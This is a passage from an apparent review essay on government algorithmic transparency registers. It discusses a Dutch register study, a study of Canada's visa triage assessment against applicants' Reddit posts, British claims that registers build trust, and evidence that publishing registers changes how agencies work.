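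The study did not find that any of these possible failures had happened. It covered one entry and eight people, none of whom took part as a welfare claimant. The participants' questions started from the entry, so the results do not show that it was worthless. But the participants needed the municipality's cooperation to get answers, and a claimant's lawyer could not count on that. De Troya and colleagues call registers an important step and warn critics not to dismiss them as insincere, because many public bodies have few staff to write them.

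### Canadian visa applicants and a published assessment

The Canadian government has published far more about its visa triage system than a register entry, which makes the system a harder test for disclosure. The system sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and can automatically determine that simple ones meet the eligibility rules, but only officers can refuse an application. The immigration department released an impact assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body.

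Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared those documents with what applicants wrote online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

The reviewers praised the system because its model is a decision tree, a series of branching rules that a person can follow. The department had rejected more complex models for that reason. But it had not published the rules, so the public could not follow them. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions on risk required a written explanation, and the department noted repeatedly that supporting documents were not public. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

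Applicants were instead concerned with their own cases and those of friends and family. One asked why officials had refused a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada. The friend had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours, which officials said was too little. Others compared waiting times, or asked whether their nationality or an American visa would make a difference. A pregnant woman worried that her parents would not get visas before the birth.

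Das and colleagues conclude that the department's openness did not reach the applicants it judges. They identify three gaps: applicants do not know how officials reach decisions, applicants from very different countries face the same rules, and the assessment hardly counts the delays applicants suffer as harm.

The posts cannot show that the triage system caused any of these problems, since officers made the refusals and people would probably complain about a slow paper system too. The study does not establish whether any of the applicants had read the assessment, and people who post about visas on Reddit are not typical of all applicants. It is convincing on a narrower point, that the published documents cover whether the model is explainable, which matters to an auditor, but don't tell applicants how much money is enough. The government might have good reason not to give a precise figure,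 since applicants could then arrange their bank balances to match.

### Understanding and trust

Governments often justify registers by saying they build trust, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service said it would assess whether Britain's existing records were achieving their original aims. It now reports on its roadmap page that in March 2026 it "analysed published records" to determine how well they increase public understanding and trust, and that this provided insights for future policy. The page gives no sample, method or result, and no fuller report seems to have appeared by early December.

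An analysis of the records could show whether officials write clearly. The government would have to ask people to find out whether they understand or trust a tool better after reading its record, and the page does not mention doing so. Participants in the BritainThinks study expected at most a slight improvement, since few people would know to look for the records.

Trust is also a questionable measure of success. If a record disclosed that a council's software often made mistakes, trust in the software ought to fall, and the disclosure would have succeeded. A government that judged its records by how reassuring they were would have a reason to leave out the error rate, which is close to what Cath and Jansen feared.

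### Effects inside agencies

There is somewhat better evidence that publication changes how officials work. In Britain, teams that tried out the template in 2022 said that filling it in helped their organisations ask useful questions (CDEI, *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard*, 2022). Nieuwenhuizen found a possible "disciplining effect" in the Netherlands, where having to publish led public bodies to take stock of their algorithms and consider the risks. She calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues see the same pattern across the research, in which registers help governments manage AI internally more than they help outsiders hold governments to account.

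The evidence comes largely from the officials, who may overstate how much they learned from a form they had to complete. An internal list might have had the same effect without the work of publishing it. The argument for publishing the list is that officials may take more care if they know a journalist could read it, even if none does.

Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that publish with similar ones that do not, but few have tried. Britain's staggered rollout could allow this comparison, because ministries had to publish first and the Government Digital Service began a campaign to help other public bodies with their records only in July 2025. A researcher could count how many tools each group tested, changed or abandoned before and after it had to publish. The count would require internal records of abandoned tools, which neither group has to release.
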